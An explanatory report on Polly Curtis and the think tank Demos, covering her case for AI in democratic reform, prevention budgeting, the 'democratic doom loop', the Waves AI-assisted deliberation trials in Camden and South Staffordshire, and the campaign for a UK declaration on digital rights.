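# Polly Curtis and Demos on AI, public trust and reform of the British state

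## Who Polly Curtis is, and her case for AI in a reformed state

Polly Curtis is a British journalist and author who has run Demos, a cross-party think tank and charity in London, since 2023. Demos researches public policy and tries to persuade ministers, officials and political parties to adopt its proposals. Under Curtis, its main subject has been the relationship between citizens and the British state, which it regards as broken. Demos treats AI as a tool that could help mend that relationship or make it worse. Curtis has published little about AI under her own name. Her main piece is a Guardian article from mid-2023, and her colleagues or guest authors wrote much of what Demos has published on AI since then.

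### From the Guardian to Demos

Curtis reported on health, social affairs and education at the Guardian, then joined its team at Parliament as Whitehall editor, covering how government makes policy. She became the paper's digital editor and then editor-in-chief of HuffPost UK. According to NHS ConfedExpo's profile *Polly Curtis*, she was later a partner at Tortoise Media and managing director of PA Media, the national news agency. She also sat on the Cairncross Review, an inquiry into how high-quality news could be financially sustainable. According to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's biography, *Non-executive Board member*, she has a lasting interest in how state power affects ordinary people and how the media can reach those the news leaves out.

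Curtis's book explains more about her later politics than her jobs do. *Behind Closed Doors*, which Virago published in February 2022, investigates social services in England and proposes a different way for the state and communities to solve problems together. After joining Demos, she returned to the subject in *Our welfare state should prevent problems, not just solve them*, an article for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation that describes a state stuck in "fire-fighting mode". Services short of money raise the threshold for stepping in, so more need goes unmet. Her example is family support, which shrank over 15 years. More children then entered a strained care system, when it was too late to help their families in any other way. Nearly everything she has since argued about the state follows that pattern, in which early savings lead to higher costs and worse lives later.

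Demos was founded in 1993, with Geoff Mulgan, now a professor at University College London, as its first director. It divides its work into four areas. Everyday Democracy aims to make citizen participation a routine part of government, and Public Service Reform covers how the state delivers help. The third area is the Citizen Economy. The fourth, Resilient Information Ecosystems, deals with the news media, platforms, AI systems and public bodies through which people learn about public affairs. A specialist team, Demos Digital, runs the fourth area and does the detailed technology work. A 2026 recruitment notice, *Associate Director, Public Service Reform*, describes the four areas as having "technology and AI shaping each", but the reform papers only partly support that description. Curtis was still signing herself chief executive in November 2026.

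### The 2023 article

*AI is powering politics – but it could also reboot democracy* begins with a 1999 television interview in which David Bowie tells Jeremy Paxman that the internet's effect on society, good and bad, will be "unimaginable". Curtis writes that in the 25 or so years since, truth and trust have declined and democratic institutions have not caught up with the internet, so generative AI has arrived when the bond between voters and politicians is already close to breaking.

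Curtis is also hopeful that AI could help voters inform themselves, involve citizens in decisions between elections, and help public services reach the people who need them. The opinion-mapping software Polis already involves citizens in this way. But she argues that none of these benefits will happen by themselves, because the companies building the technology have commercial reasons to build other things. Government would have to push for them, and in mid-2023 she could find little sign that it was doing so. Four digital policy processes were under way, and none had democracy as a stated aim.

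The comparison with the internet is the weak point in Curtis's case. If commercial incentives spoiled the internet, readers need a reason to expect better of AI, and she offers only the possibility that policy might be different this time. Her argument is therefore mostly about government, so it is fair to ask what government has done since.

Of her three uses for AI, public services have gone furthest, at least in what officials say they want. Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and the country's most senior civil servant, gave a lecture on "rewiring the state" at the London School of Economics on 10 November 2026. Jess Sargeant, Demos's director of policy, attended. In Demos's comment on the *Cabinet Secretary's lecture on the future civil service* (2026), Sargeant credited Romeo with identifying the right issues, among them "using AI to make public services more human". But she thought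 the proposed solutions were too small for the problem, and wanted a civil service that involves citizens in making policy. Demos was therefore still asking for more participation three years on, though by then it had begun Waves, its own trial of AI-supported deliberation in two English councils.

Informing voters looks harder than it did in 2023. Curtis had hoped AI would help voters, but her staff now also treat it as a source of error. The reading list in another Demos recruitment notice, *Associate Director (Digital Policy)*, includes *Electoral Hallucinations*, a paper on protecting British elections in a world of chatbots.

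Her point about incentives also remains relevant. In *Work in Progress*, an October 2026 guest paper for Demos, Mulgan and Alex Fischer, of the Australian Resilient Democracy Network, draw on more than 50 democratic innovations from over 25 countries. They call for deliberate investment in "cognitive infrastructure", meaning systems that help a democracy use what its citizens collectively know. Their call suggests that neither the market nor the Treasury is already making that investment. On naming democracy as an aim, Demos has since campaigned for a declaration on digital rights, a government statement of the rights that should guide technology policy.

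Curtis's remark in the article that fear of "killer robots" hides the social harms of AI has aged less well. The timing partly explains why she made it. In May 2023 several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed a one-sentence statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and newspapers covered it widely.

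Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of her claim that worry about catastrophe crowds out worry about everyday harm. They ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and published them in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which still concerned them more.

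That counts against Curtis on the public. She has a better case on ministers, because they have limited time, while a survey respondent can be concerned about many issues at once. Within months of her article, the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems rather than on democracy.

Even so, "killer robots" is a caricature of the position she was dismissing. The serious argument for attending to catastrophic risk is that capable AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended, or help a malicious person do something previously out of reach, and that even a modest probability of irreversible loss deserves a good deal of effort. Even if social harms are being neglected, that doesn't make such a loss less likely. Curtis was right to want damage to democracy on the agenda, but her remark is not a reason to drop other risks.

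### Prevention, and services built on relationships

The article is easier to understand alongside the two reform papers that the research library APO lists in its entry *Polly Curtis*. *The Preventative Shift* starts from the problem she had described in social services. Meeting demand for public services uses up the money that might have reduced that demand, and government cannot break the cycle until it finds a way to put prevention ahead of day-to-day spending. The paper proposes changing the culture of public organisations, which should learn to think "prevention first".

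Demos's most concrete proposal, made in 2023, is for the Treasury to give each department a separate limit for preventive spending, called the Preventative Departmental Expenditure Limit (PDEL). Departments already have one limit for day-to-day spending and another for capital, such as buildings and equipment, so that a department short of money cannot easily use its capital budget to pay wages. Prevention has had no such protection. Youth clubs and emergency care placements are funded from the same budget, and when money runs short the youth club is cut, because closing it does no immediate harm.

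The government has now adopted the idea. John Healey, Andy Burnham's Chancellor, announced a protected prevention budget in the Budget on 28 October 2026. *Healey sets October date for Autumn Budget* (Dunton, 2026) had earlier described this as the new prime minister's first Budget. Curtis welcomed the announcement two weeks later in a Demos blog post, *The Milburn Review could be a blueprint* (2026), and said the protected budget would start with the 2027 Spending Review. Demos is not the only think tank to claim the idea. The Institute for Government, in *Protecting spending on prevention could be transformational* (2026), wrote that the Chancellor had taken on one of its key recommendations. The two think tanks may well have helped each other, and it would be rash to credit the result to either.

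How much has been won is also unclear. The National Centre for Creative Health, in *What the October 2026 Budget means for creative health* (2026), found very little new money in the Budget for health, culture or communities, and noted that the government will spend the coming year deciding what counts as prevention. The Centre's own list of candidates includes healthy habits, secure housing, bus services, mentoring for teenagers at risk of crime, and preparation for national emergencies. Under such a wide definition, a department could meet its new limit by relabelling what it already spends, without preventing anything more. Ringfencing money for prevention also does not increase the amount available.

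Curtis's post applies the idea to the million or more young people in Britain who are not in education, employment or training. Alan Milburn, a former health secretary, was about to publish the final report of his review of the problem. Curtis quotes his interim report's finding that for every £1 the state spends on helping young people into work, it spends around £25 on benefits. That ratio doesn't show whether spending another pound on help would save more than a pound in benefits, which depends on how well the help works. Curtis says that earlier schemes such as Kickstart did some good but closed before they could change the underlying system. Milburn expected savings to take about a decade, or two parliaments, which explains why she cares so much about a rule that outlasts a bad year.

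She also wants ministers to set clear outcomes but leave councils and mayors to decide how to reach them, with the money and powers to do so. Demos research on left-behind neighbourhoods found that almost all small businesses there fail to work with local organisations in at least one important way, although such firms employ most people and take on a large share of apprentices. Curtis proposes local coalitions of employers, schools, colleges and councils, and points to Bradford's SkillsHouse as one that already works.

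Relational public services are the other half of the programme, and Demos had the idea before Curtis joined. Her predecessor as chief executive, Polly Mackenzie (2021), wrote *The Social State*, whose subtitle calls for a move "from transactional to relational public services". Renewing a passport is a transaction and needs no lasting relationship. But when a family is sliding towards crisis, somebody has to notice early, and the parents have to trust that person enough to admit that things are going wrong. Prevention therefore depends on relationships, at least in the services Curtis knows best, so a protected budget that paid only for leaflets and risk scores would not achieve what she wants.

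*Upgrading Democracy* widens this into a proposal for a new deal between citizen and state. The paper presents Britain as part of a global democratic emergency and sets out six lines of inquiry in *Upgrading democracy*:

- more participatory and deliberative policymaking, under the name of everyday democracy
- public services for people
- empowered communities
- information for democracy
- "optimising to depolarise"
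- the role of citizens themselves in winning back trust

They are topics for research more than finished policies, and Demos has been developing them since. Its latest paper on central government is *Northcote-Trevelyan 2.0* (2026), named after the Victorian report that gave Britain a civil service appointed on merit. In it, Curtis's colleagues Aidan Garner and Jess Sargeant argue that Whitehall should set direction and national standards and leave local leaders free to respond to their own communities. They want public services to be more accountable to citizens and less accountable to central government.

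### The democratic doom loop

All these proposals rest on a theory of decline that Demos calls the democratic doom loop, in which mistrust makes government less effective and poor results deepen the mistrust. Miriam Levin of Demos gives the fullest popular account in *How to reverse the democratic doom loop and start a hope loop*. She concludes that neither technocratic policymaking nor simple political "deliverables" will break the cycle, and proposes Everyday Democracy instead. The theory combines several causal claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

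It is easy to show that trust is low. An article in the parliamentary magazine The House, *Renewing Britain will be difficult and divisive*, written after Labour's 2024 election victory, reports Demos polling in which only 43 per cent of people believed that politicians act in their interests. That figure describes a starting point, but it cannot show that there is a cycle.

The claim that mistrust leads to worse government is the least supported part of the argument. The House article suggests that ministers have to do things that are difficult, divisive or costly to individuals, such as building 1.5 million homes or meeting climate targets, and that people who distrust them will not cooperate. This is plausible, but a government with a large majority can pass laws even if the public distrusts it, so the damage would have to come through people refusing to cooperate or ministers losing their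 nerve. Both presumably happen sometimes, but opinion polls do not show how often, or how much worse government becomes as a result.

There is a stronger case for the step from poor results back to mistrust. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, has its own doom loop and states flatly in *The legitimacy trap* that "effective delivery builds trust". In *The causes of populism*, the Future Governance Forum sums up a series of reports on public opinion from July 2025 as a view that many voters seem to share: nothing works, and the people in charge are "either useless or just don't care". The Forum thinks this view is unfair in many respects, though rooted in real disempowerment.

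Those two complaints call for different remedies. Shorter waiting lists would answer the complaint about uselessness, but they might do little for someone who thinks that politicians don't care. Participation is meant to address this second complaint, so the case for Everyday Democracy is stronger if the second is the bigger one. Whether it is bigger is unclear from the Forum's summary.

The effect of mistrust on democracy itself is better established. Kelly (2025), in *Political distrust and preferences for regime type*, points out that most earlier research compared different people at a single moment, which cannot separate cause from effect. Kelly combined experiments with panel data, which follow the same people over time, and found that distrust causes people to lose support for democracy and become more favourable to authoritarian rule. This is good evidence that the stakes are as high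 as Curtis says, but it covers only the effects of distrust and does not test the loop itself.

The word "doom" is justified only if the links are also strong. Suppose trust falls by ten points, government gets worse as a result, and the worse government lowers trust by another five. If each further fall is half the one before, the total loss settles at twenty points, which is bad but stable. Trust would keep falling without limit only if each fall were at least as large as the one before. The more modest claim, that mistrust and poor government make each other worse, is much easier to defend and still well worth acting on.

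In a more recent Demos essay, *The Digital-Democratic Doom Loop*, Phil Tinline (2026) argues that falling trust, economic stagnation and rising inequality make people angry, and that they direct this anger at democratic institutions when private power, above all big technology companies, deserves more of it. If Tinline is right, a state could improve its services and consult its citizens and still be blamed for things it does not control. Curtis complained in 2023 about what technology companies have reason to build, but Tinline objects to how much power they hold, which better public services would not reduce.

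### Where AI fits, and the Blair alternative

AI features little in the reform papers. None of the six lines of inquiry in *Upgrading Democracy* names it, and only "information for democracy" obviously leads to it. *The Preventative Shift* presents its problem as one of budgets and habits. Garner and Sargeant describe their Whitehall reforms in terms of power, money and accountability. When Demos advertised in 2026 for someone to lead its public service work, it listed AI and digital transformation, along with devolution, among the circumstances the recruit would have to deal with. The 2023 article is still where Curtis connects AI to reform, and she does so by describing what AI could do.

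By contrast, the Tony Blair Institute, which the former prime minister founded, has a model of public service reform in which data and AI drive the change. Its 2024 paper *Governing in the Age of AI* proposes an AI assistant to guide each citizen through public services, AI support for front-line staff, and a simulation in which policymakers could test their ideas. On this view, the state is slow and expensive because its systems predate the technology, and new systems will make new kinds of service possible.

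Curtis and the Blair Institute both think the present state cannot be rescued by running it a little better, and both want help to arrive earlier and to fit the person receiving it. Curtis's hope that AI could target services is also consistent with the Institute's views. They differ over what is scarce. If a council could predict from its records which families are heading for trouble, the Blair Institute would see the prediction as the breakthrough. Someone who has read Curtis on the care system would ask who will visit the family, whether that person has time to come back the next week, and whether the family will open up to an official sent by a computer.

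The phrase about making services "more human" obscures the same disagreement. AI can do that by taking over a social worker's paperwork and freeing, say, an hour a day. A Treasury short of money will treat that hour as a saving and cut the number of social workers. Curtis's programme needs the hour to go to families, which is a decision software can't make.

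## Citizen participation: the Citizens' White Paper and the Waves trial

In 2023 Curtis hoped that AI would help involve citizens in decisions between elections. A year later, in *Citizens' White Paper*, Levin, Curtis and colleagues (2024) advised the new Labour government on how to make public participation a normal part of national policymaking. The four authors came from Demos and Involve, a charity that specialises in public participation. Their detailed plan relies mainly on people meeting and talking, though, and lists AI among the subjects citizens might usefully discuss, alongside sentencing, pensions and assisted dying. Waves, Demos's later €1 million trial, is based on the idea of using AI to run the discussion.

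Both projects depend on deliberation, a structured discussion in which people get information and time, hear each other and weigh trade-offs before they reach a view. Deliberation takes longer and costs more than a survey, which collects the opinions people already have, but it lets them change their minds.

### A plan for Whitehall

The Citizens' White Paper draws on interviews with seven former or shadow ministers and ten current or former senior civil servants, a workshop for 14 officials, and discussions with 34 members of the public, from people who never vote to people who always do. A group of 22 academics, policymakers and practitioners then spent two and a half days designing most of its nine recommendations.

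The quickest proposal was to attach a panel of 100 randomly selected people to each of the five boards overseeing Keir Starmer's "missions", his government's main priorities. Departments could draw on a standing pool of 2,500 citizens and get help from a central team of experts. The prime minister would also announce at least three national citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot to reflect the population deliberate on a question and make recommendations. From the third year, officials preparing a bill would have to show how they had involved the public, or explain why they had not, before the bill could go to Parliament. Select committees would involve citizens in their inquiries and in checking how laws had worked, and an independent body would set standards.

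The Citizens' White Paper puts the cost at £21.9 million to £31.2 million in the first year. The higher figure is just under 6 per cent of what civil departments spent on policy research in 2022. The paper proposes taking the money from research and consultation budgets. The sum is small for a government, but those budgets already pay for other work, some of which would have to stop.

In a survey of 2,073 adults in June 2024, 63 per cent said they would probably accept an invitation to take part, though agreeing in a survey is easier than giving up several weekends. The most common deterrent, which 41 per cent chose, was the belief that the government would not listen. The Citizens' White Paper reports that 76 per cent of people have little or no trust in politicians to decide in the public's best interests, but also that 43 per cent believe politicians do decide that way. It is hard to see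 how both figures could come from the same question.

Some of the politicians they interviewed disliked the idea. One former minister objected that people who have studied an issue in an assembly no longer react as the public would. That is true, but an assembly is meant to show what people might think if they had the time and the evidence. Still, a minister can't assume that everyone else will come to the same view. In Ireland, the public did agree with the citizens' assembly on abortion, where 64 per cent of members voted for terminations without restrictions. Later, 66.4 per cent of voters backed repeal of the constitutional ban.

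Another former minister did not want to give away power and still take the blame. The Citizens' White Paper responds by leaving the final decision with elected politicians. This probably makes the plan acceptable to ministers, but they could ignore the citizens' advice, which is what the 41 per cent were worried about.

The Citizens' White Paper proposed first steps for Starmer's mission boards and his first hundred days, and that period has passed. Demos again called for more public involvement in its comment on the Cabinet Secretary's lecture, which suggests participation is still not routine in Whitehall.

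### How Polis finds agreement

Thousands of people can't hold one conversation, so digital democracy projects often begin with software that maps opinion. Polis is the best-known example. Before Curtis arrived, Demos used it with the Cabinet Office for the 2021 integrated review of security, defence, development and foreign policy.

A participant in Polis can write a short statement, and everyone else can agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply, which prevents long arguments. The software stores the votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It uses the grid to place people on a map, with those who vote alike close together, and then divides the map into groups, without needing data on anybody's age or party. To find common ground, it calculates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together.

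Suppose 100 residents vote on statements about their town centre, and Polis finds a group of 80 and a group of 20. In the large group, 76 people agree with "Close the high street to cars", as does one person in the small group, making 77 per cent of residents. "Run buses later in the evening" has the support of 56 people in the large group and 14 in the small one, or 70 per cent. The car ban would win an ordinary poll. Polis, however, multiplies the share of each group that agrees, so the car ban scores 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, while the later buses score 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The buses score higher because most people in both groups want them. The real calculation also includes a small correction for statements with few votes.

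This helps a council see where a compromise might lie. But the residents have not discussed who would pay for the buses, and support might fall if they did. Polis can find agreement without deliberation, so Waves combines large online exercises with a smaller group that has time to talk.

### Waves in Camden

Citizens' assemblies cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, which most councils cannot afford. In *Democracy, tech, people and power*, Levin presents Waves as a way to make deliberation easier, quicker and cheaper. She leads the project with Carl Miller, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded it. The main accounts of Waves come from Curtis's colleagues and partners, not from Curtis herself.

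Three suppliers provided the technology for the first trial, on adult social care in the London borough of Camden. Remesh runs a survey in which people answer in their own words and vote on each other's answers. PSi puts people into small audio discussions, then has them vote on which ideas to carry forward. CASM Technology built KnowMore, which uses generative AI to answer questions from a fixed set of trusted documents. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the trial's four phases.

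| Phase | Who took part | What they did | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: September to October 2025 | More than 1,200 residents | Answered an open question about care | Remesh |
| 2: November to December 2025 | 41 selected residents | Learned about care, ranked priorities and proposed actions | Zoom, PSi, KnowMore |
| 3: January to February 2026 | More than 550 residents | Commented on the emerging ideas | Remesh |
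| 4: February to March 2026 | 30 of the 41 | Agreed what to expect from each part of the care system | Zoom |

Residents first answered a question about what would matter most if they, or someone they loved, needed care and support. They spent 11 minutes on average and gave 2,235 answers. No participant could read them all, so Remesh shows each person a sample and predicts how that person would have voted on the rest. This prediction was the main AI step, but Camden did not use the results because the supplier had not resolved the council's technical queries. The project team and council data staff identified ten themes in the answers.

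For the next phase, the Sortition Foundation, which specialises in random selection, chose 50 people from nearly 800 volunteers, and 41 attended. Levin had planned for 100. Over three online sessions, the participants heard from experts, then used PSi to rank the ten themes. They put choice and control first and fair, affordable funding second. They also proposed 142 actions, which staff condensed to 71.

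Ranking those 71 actions on PSi did not go well. To fit them all into the available time, the software cut discussions to ten minutes and dropped the least popular ideas after each round. It eliminated some ideas before most of the panel had discussed them. PSi's AI analysis was also less mature than the council expected, and staff had to check its findings by hand. Hardly anyone used KnowMore. Some people said they had no time for it, and others said they had not thought of it or found it awkward.

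After the wider public had commented, the panel met for another 12 hours, this time only on Zoom. Members wrote expectations for individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. Each of the five sets won between 83 and 97 per cent support, above the 73 per cent the panel had set as the threshold for consensus.

Camden Council's report on the policy findings, *We Care* (2026), lists the participants' requests. They want the council to give clearer advice about care, listen to unpaid carers and involve residents in choosing care providers. They want national standards and stable funding from the government, an independent body to assess that funding, and a law requiring ministers to follow the body's advice. The council admits that some groups ran out of time and left tensions unresolved.

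The final expectations do not include the top-ranked idea on PSi, which was for the council to bring more care in-house. The council says that later phases "gently challenged" the early ideas. People often drop proposals when they learn more about the costs, and the earlier ranking was poor. But Camden helped to design and run the sessions, and it would have had to pay for the change. An independent observer could have said whether residents changed their own minds or followed the council's lead.

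### Facilitators, human and automated

A trained facilitator keeps a discussion moving and gives quiet people a chance to speak. The need for facilitators limits the size of a deliberation, because a thousand people in groups of eight would need 125 of them. Software that could do the job would make much larger exercises affordable.

In the second phase, facilitators led some discussions, while in others residents mostly managed by themselves and the software prompted anyone who had not spoken. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a staff member who had doubted that the self-run discussions would work reports that people struggled at first and improved with practice. Across the sessions, 83 to 93 per cent agreed that they had opportunities to share their ideas. But some groups sat in silence, and one participant noticed two people who "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous.

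Those findings are compatible, because people can have an opportunity to speak without taking it. If all 41 people answered the survey, between three and seven in each session did not agree that they had the opportunity, and they may be the people a facilitator would have helped. In the final phase, back on Zoom, everyone agreed that they had the opportunity. The older method seems to have done better, although 11 people had left by then and the rest knew each other better.

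In *Solid State*, Donaghy describes a more hopeful case from Taiwan, an online assembly in March 2024 at which 450 people drew up recommendations on disinformation in one afternoon. AI transcribed the discussions, limited disruption and encouraged quiet participants. The recommendations later became law. So automated facilitation can support a large event whose recommendations a government will use. But Donaghy doesn't compare the AI with human facilitators, so the case doesn't show whether quieter people said more or anyone thought harder about the trade-offs.

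### Who took part, and what AI added

The 2021 census counted about 210,000 people in Camden. The 1,200 who answered the opening question were about 0.6 per cent of the population, and the 1,500 or so who took part at any stage were about 0.7 per cent. The panel of 41 included roughly one resident in 5,000.

Those percentages matter less than they seem to, because a random sample of 1,200 people can measure opinion to within about three percentage points whether the population is 200,000 or 50 million. But these 1,200 people were not a random sample, because they chose to take part. Only 29 per cent were men, though the council had tried hard to reach them. Just over half rented their homes from the council, while only about a third of Camden households rent from any social landlord. The council had emailed its own tenants directly, which probably explains some of the difference.

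The exercise reached people whom councils usually miss. In the first phase, 59 per cent of participants had never taken part in a council decision, and 64 per cent had never drawn on care. Random selection also made the panel broadly resemble Camden's population. But the selectors could only choose from people who had already answered a survey and volunteered for more. Even a panel balanced by age or ethnicity could be made up of residents who trusted the council more, or cared more about social care, than their neighbours did.

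The Waves trial in Camden widened participation, but the deliberation stayed small. Far more people took part than could fit in a room, but most of them gave a short written answer and voted on other people's answers. In Camden, 41 people heard evidence and argued about it, fewer than the 108 in the Climate Assembly UK of 2020. The trial therefore does not support the conclusion in Demos's blog post that AI can help to scale deliberation. Camden Council's report to its cabinet, *We Care* (2026), credits the large turnout to outreach and trusted local organisations, and says the council still prefers meetings that are wholly or partly in person.

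The trial is weak evidence against AI in general, since the council set aside the predictions and few people opened KnowMore. Better models might well fix the analysis that staff had to redo, but they would not help residents who forget the tool is there.

The savings are also uncertain. Camden's £31,500 budget for delivering the project was far less than the £720,000 that Climate Assembly UK cost, but it excluded council and Demos staff time, reporting and evaluation. The software was supposed to save staff time, so the budget can't show whether it did.

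### A harder test in South Staffordshire

The second trial began in April 2026 on a different platform. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy*, report that more than 1,000 residents took part through Comhairle, open-source software from the Scottish company CrownShy. Comhairle combines an adapted version of Polis with tools for online meetings and surveys. CrownShy is also building two chatbots. One answers questions from approved material, and the other interviews people and turns their views into statements, which they can edit or reject. The interviewing chatbot could help people who find it hard to write down an opinion, though it might also make everyone's opinions sound alike. Sanders and Schneier illustrate both chatbots with a discussion of Scotland's space industry, so South Staffordshire may not have used them.

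The subject there is the district's next local plan, which decides where to build. Most people in Camden could agree that care should be kind and affordable. New housing is more divisive, because saving a field in one village may mean more houses in the next. National policy requires the council to plan for around 12,000 homes by 2045, so residents can influence where the homes go but can't refuse them.

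Wheaton Aston Parish Council's *Shaping South Staffordshire* advertised £250 for panel members who completed four online sessions in June and July. A wider survey followed in August and September, and South Staffordshire Council's *Shaping South Staffordshire* scheduled the final discussions for October. The council promises to explain how people's ideas shape the plan alongside expert research and legally required consultations. Anyone who works in or visits the district could take part, which makes it harder to say whom the results represent.

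Neither trial appears to have had an independent evaluation yet. The think tank New Local is recording the lessons, but it is one of the project's partners. Its *Co-designing Waves* (2025) asks whether deliberation gives people more trust in the outcome, and what happens to the wider public, who may have taken little or no part.

### Does advice build trust?

The best evidence that public participation could raise trust in government comes from an experiment in the Citizens' White Paper. Some survey respondents read a story in which the government used a citizens' assembly to inform a decision, while others read one with no public involvement. In the first group, 44 per cent trusted the government to decide in people's best interests, compared with 35 per cent in the second. A nine-point difference is worthwhile, particularly as respondents had only read about an assembly. But the government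 in the story used the assembly, so the result can't show what happens to trust when a government holds one and ignores it.

Participants may respond more strongly. When 47 residents of Westminster joined a climate assembly in 2023, the share who trusted the council to act on their recommendations rose from 52 to 73 per cent. They answered just after the assembly, before they could know whether the council would act. Levin and colleagues warn that inviting participation and then ignoring it can damage trust, so an early rise could turn into a larger fall.

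The report to Camden's cabinet in July 2026 asked councillors to "note" the residents' expectations and sought no formal decision on them. It said the council would improve its advice on care, send the findings to Louise Casey's national commission on social care, and bring the participants back in the autumn to hear what had happened. The council would also use the findings in a new care strategy, due for cabinet approval in 2027.

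A council can earn a panel's trust without following its advice. It has other residents to consider and a budget to balance, and a clear refusal with reasons may satisfy people better than a vague promise. But residents need to be able to tell whether their advice made a difference, and in Camden that will be difficult. The council says it already does most of what they suggested, and many of the final expectations are so general that it could claim to have met them without changing anything. It would have been much easier to check whether the council had brought care in-house.

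## The campaign for digital rights and the government's AI plan

Waves gave residents of two districts a say over care and housing. Curtis and Demos also want a declaration on digital rights to guide larger, national decisions about which public services should use AI and what protection people get when it goes wrong. They began asking for one in February 2025, a month after ministers committed to using AI across public services.

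### What ministers agreed to

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the 50 recommendations in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), and ministers published a reply to each. They agreed to 47, partly agreed to two (on licensing British media for AI training and on visas for graduates), and put one, on copyright, out to consultation.

Sixteen recommendations concern public services, and ministers accepted them all. Clifford wanted departments to "scan, pilot, scale". Officials would first look for jobs that AI could do, and each of the government's missions would have an AI lead. Pilots would get small sums quickly and face more checks as the spending grew. Successful pilots would get central funding and senior support to expand, and would use shared software that could handle tens or even hundreds of millions of exchanges with citizens.

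The government used the word "agree" for both firm commitments and weaker ones. It said it would appoint the AI leads and set up a team to build prototypes. But in six of the sixteen replies, including those on faster procurement and the shared software, it promised only to explore or "scope" the options.

In the foreword, Keir Starmer wrote that AI would give front-line staff time for "the human, face-to-face aspects of their job". But none of the sixteen recommendations reserves the saved time for that purpose.

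None of them involves asking the public which uses of AI it would accept, either. Clifford did want officials to consider "user needs", but a benefits website can meet those needs while software its users have never heard of decides whom to investigate. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness objected that the plan made "no mention of human rights" and offered little action on risk.

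On safety, ministers did promise to consult on a law covering the most powerful future models and to give a legal footing to the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests such models. They set a date of spring 2025.

### A declaration without legal force

Demos had already criticised rules that lack the force of law. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper that gave existing regulators five principles for AI, such as fairness and transparency, with no new law behind them. Ellen Judson, who ran Demos's research centre on social media, approved of the principles but said they needed "the teeth of legal obligations". She argued in Demos's *Principles alone won’t be enough to protect citizens’ human rights* that without such obligations, Britain would get a patchwork of guidance that did little to change incentives.

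The open letter that Curtis signed in February 2025 was milder. Her five co-signatories included Gina Neff, who runs a Cambridge research centre on technology and democracy, and Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free speech online. The signatories welcomed the economic aims of Clifford's plan. They asked the government to draw up a declaration through public deliberation, create a national digital rights network, and use the declaration in later policy. They said the declaration would not be legally binding. The letter isn't Curtis's alone, but it is better evidence of her views than the reports her colleagues wrote.

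Judson's 2023 objection that principles without law would change little also applies to the declaration proposed in the 2025 letter. The best reply is probably that a government that had just accepted nearly every recommendation in a plan for growth was unlikely to want new regulation, but might have signed a statement. Ministers would also find it more awkward to ignore a text that members of the public had helped to write. But that pressure works best on the minister who made the promise, and Britain had a new prime minister within 18 months.

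A companion report, *Advancing Digital Rights in 2025* (Perry, Adan and colleagues, 2025), combined a review of earlier research with interviews, a roundtable and a policy workshop. Hannah Perry now directs Demos Digital, and the project was a collaboration with Oxford researchers. The report's foreign models include the European Union's declaration on digital rights and principles, South Korea's Digital Bill of Rights and the United Nations' Global Digital Compact. The South Korean government helped to pay for the research, which presents that government's own bill of rights as a model.

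The European case is the most useful one for Britain, and it is not very encouraging. The EU's declaration, signed in December 2022, states explicitly that it does not change the law. Europeans' protection comes from the legislation around it, above all the data protection rules, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the AI Act. The European Commission had proposed all three before the declaration existed, so the declaration can't have prompted them, though it may have helped to explain or defend them. Britain has its own version of the data protection rules but no equivalent of the AI Act, so a British declaration would have had less legislation to support it.

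### The larger demand of 2026

A year later, Demos made a much larger demand in *A declaration on digital rights*, published on 10 February 2026. The report drew on consultations with more than 40 experts on technology and human rights, in Britain and abroad, and concluded that data-driven technologies are undermining seven key human rights.

They still wanted a declaration, but now with binding regulation across all sectors. They also called for bans ("red lines") on uses of technology that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights, and for transparency, accountability and redress when things go wrong. In the letter they had proposed that the public deliberate on the declaration, and in the report they extended this to taking part in governing AI more generally. The report's five demands did not include the national network.

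This deals with most of Judson's objection, because the law would now provide the enforcement. It also makes the declaration less useful, since someone wronged by a public body would go to court under the new law rather than rely on a statement of intent. The declaration would matter most before Parliament legislated, as a way of finding out where people think the red lines should be.

Experts can't settle that by themselves. Suppose software checks 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It therefore flags 900 claims correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so about 85 per cent of the people under suspicion have done nothing wrong. Many people might accept that if a flag leads to a polite phone call, but they might want the system banned if a flag stops the payment. Experts can work out the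 error rate, but everyone should have a say in how much wrongful suspicion to tolerate.

Interviews with experts are a good way to identify kinds of harm, but a poor way to learn how common they are. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, heard similar concerns from a wider range of witnesses. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes actual cases of systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and of others that scan faces in public places without consent. The committee concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy, all of which a prisoner might need if software wrongly labelled them as dangerous.

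### The government's answer

A member of the House of Lords asked ministers for their assessment of Demos's report. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered for the government on 9 March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Technology*, 2026). She said the Human Rights Act 1998 already lets people uphold their rights in British courts, which interpret those rights flexibly enough to keep up with new technology. She added that Britain had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first legally binding international agreement on AI and human rights, and would implement it in a "proportionate, innovation-friendly way". She did not assess the report or mention a declaration.

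This is a strong reply to the 2025 letter, because a judge can enforce the Human Rights Act against a council or a department, and nobody could have enforced the declaration Curtis first asked for. It is a weaker reply to the 2026 report, which asks for new law and for ways to use it.

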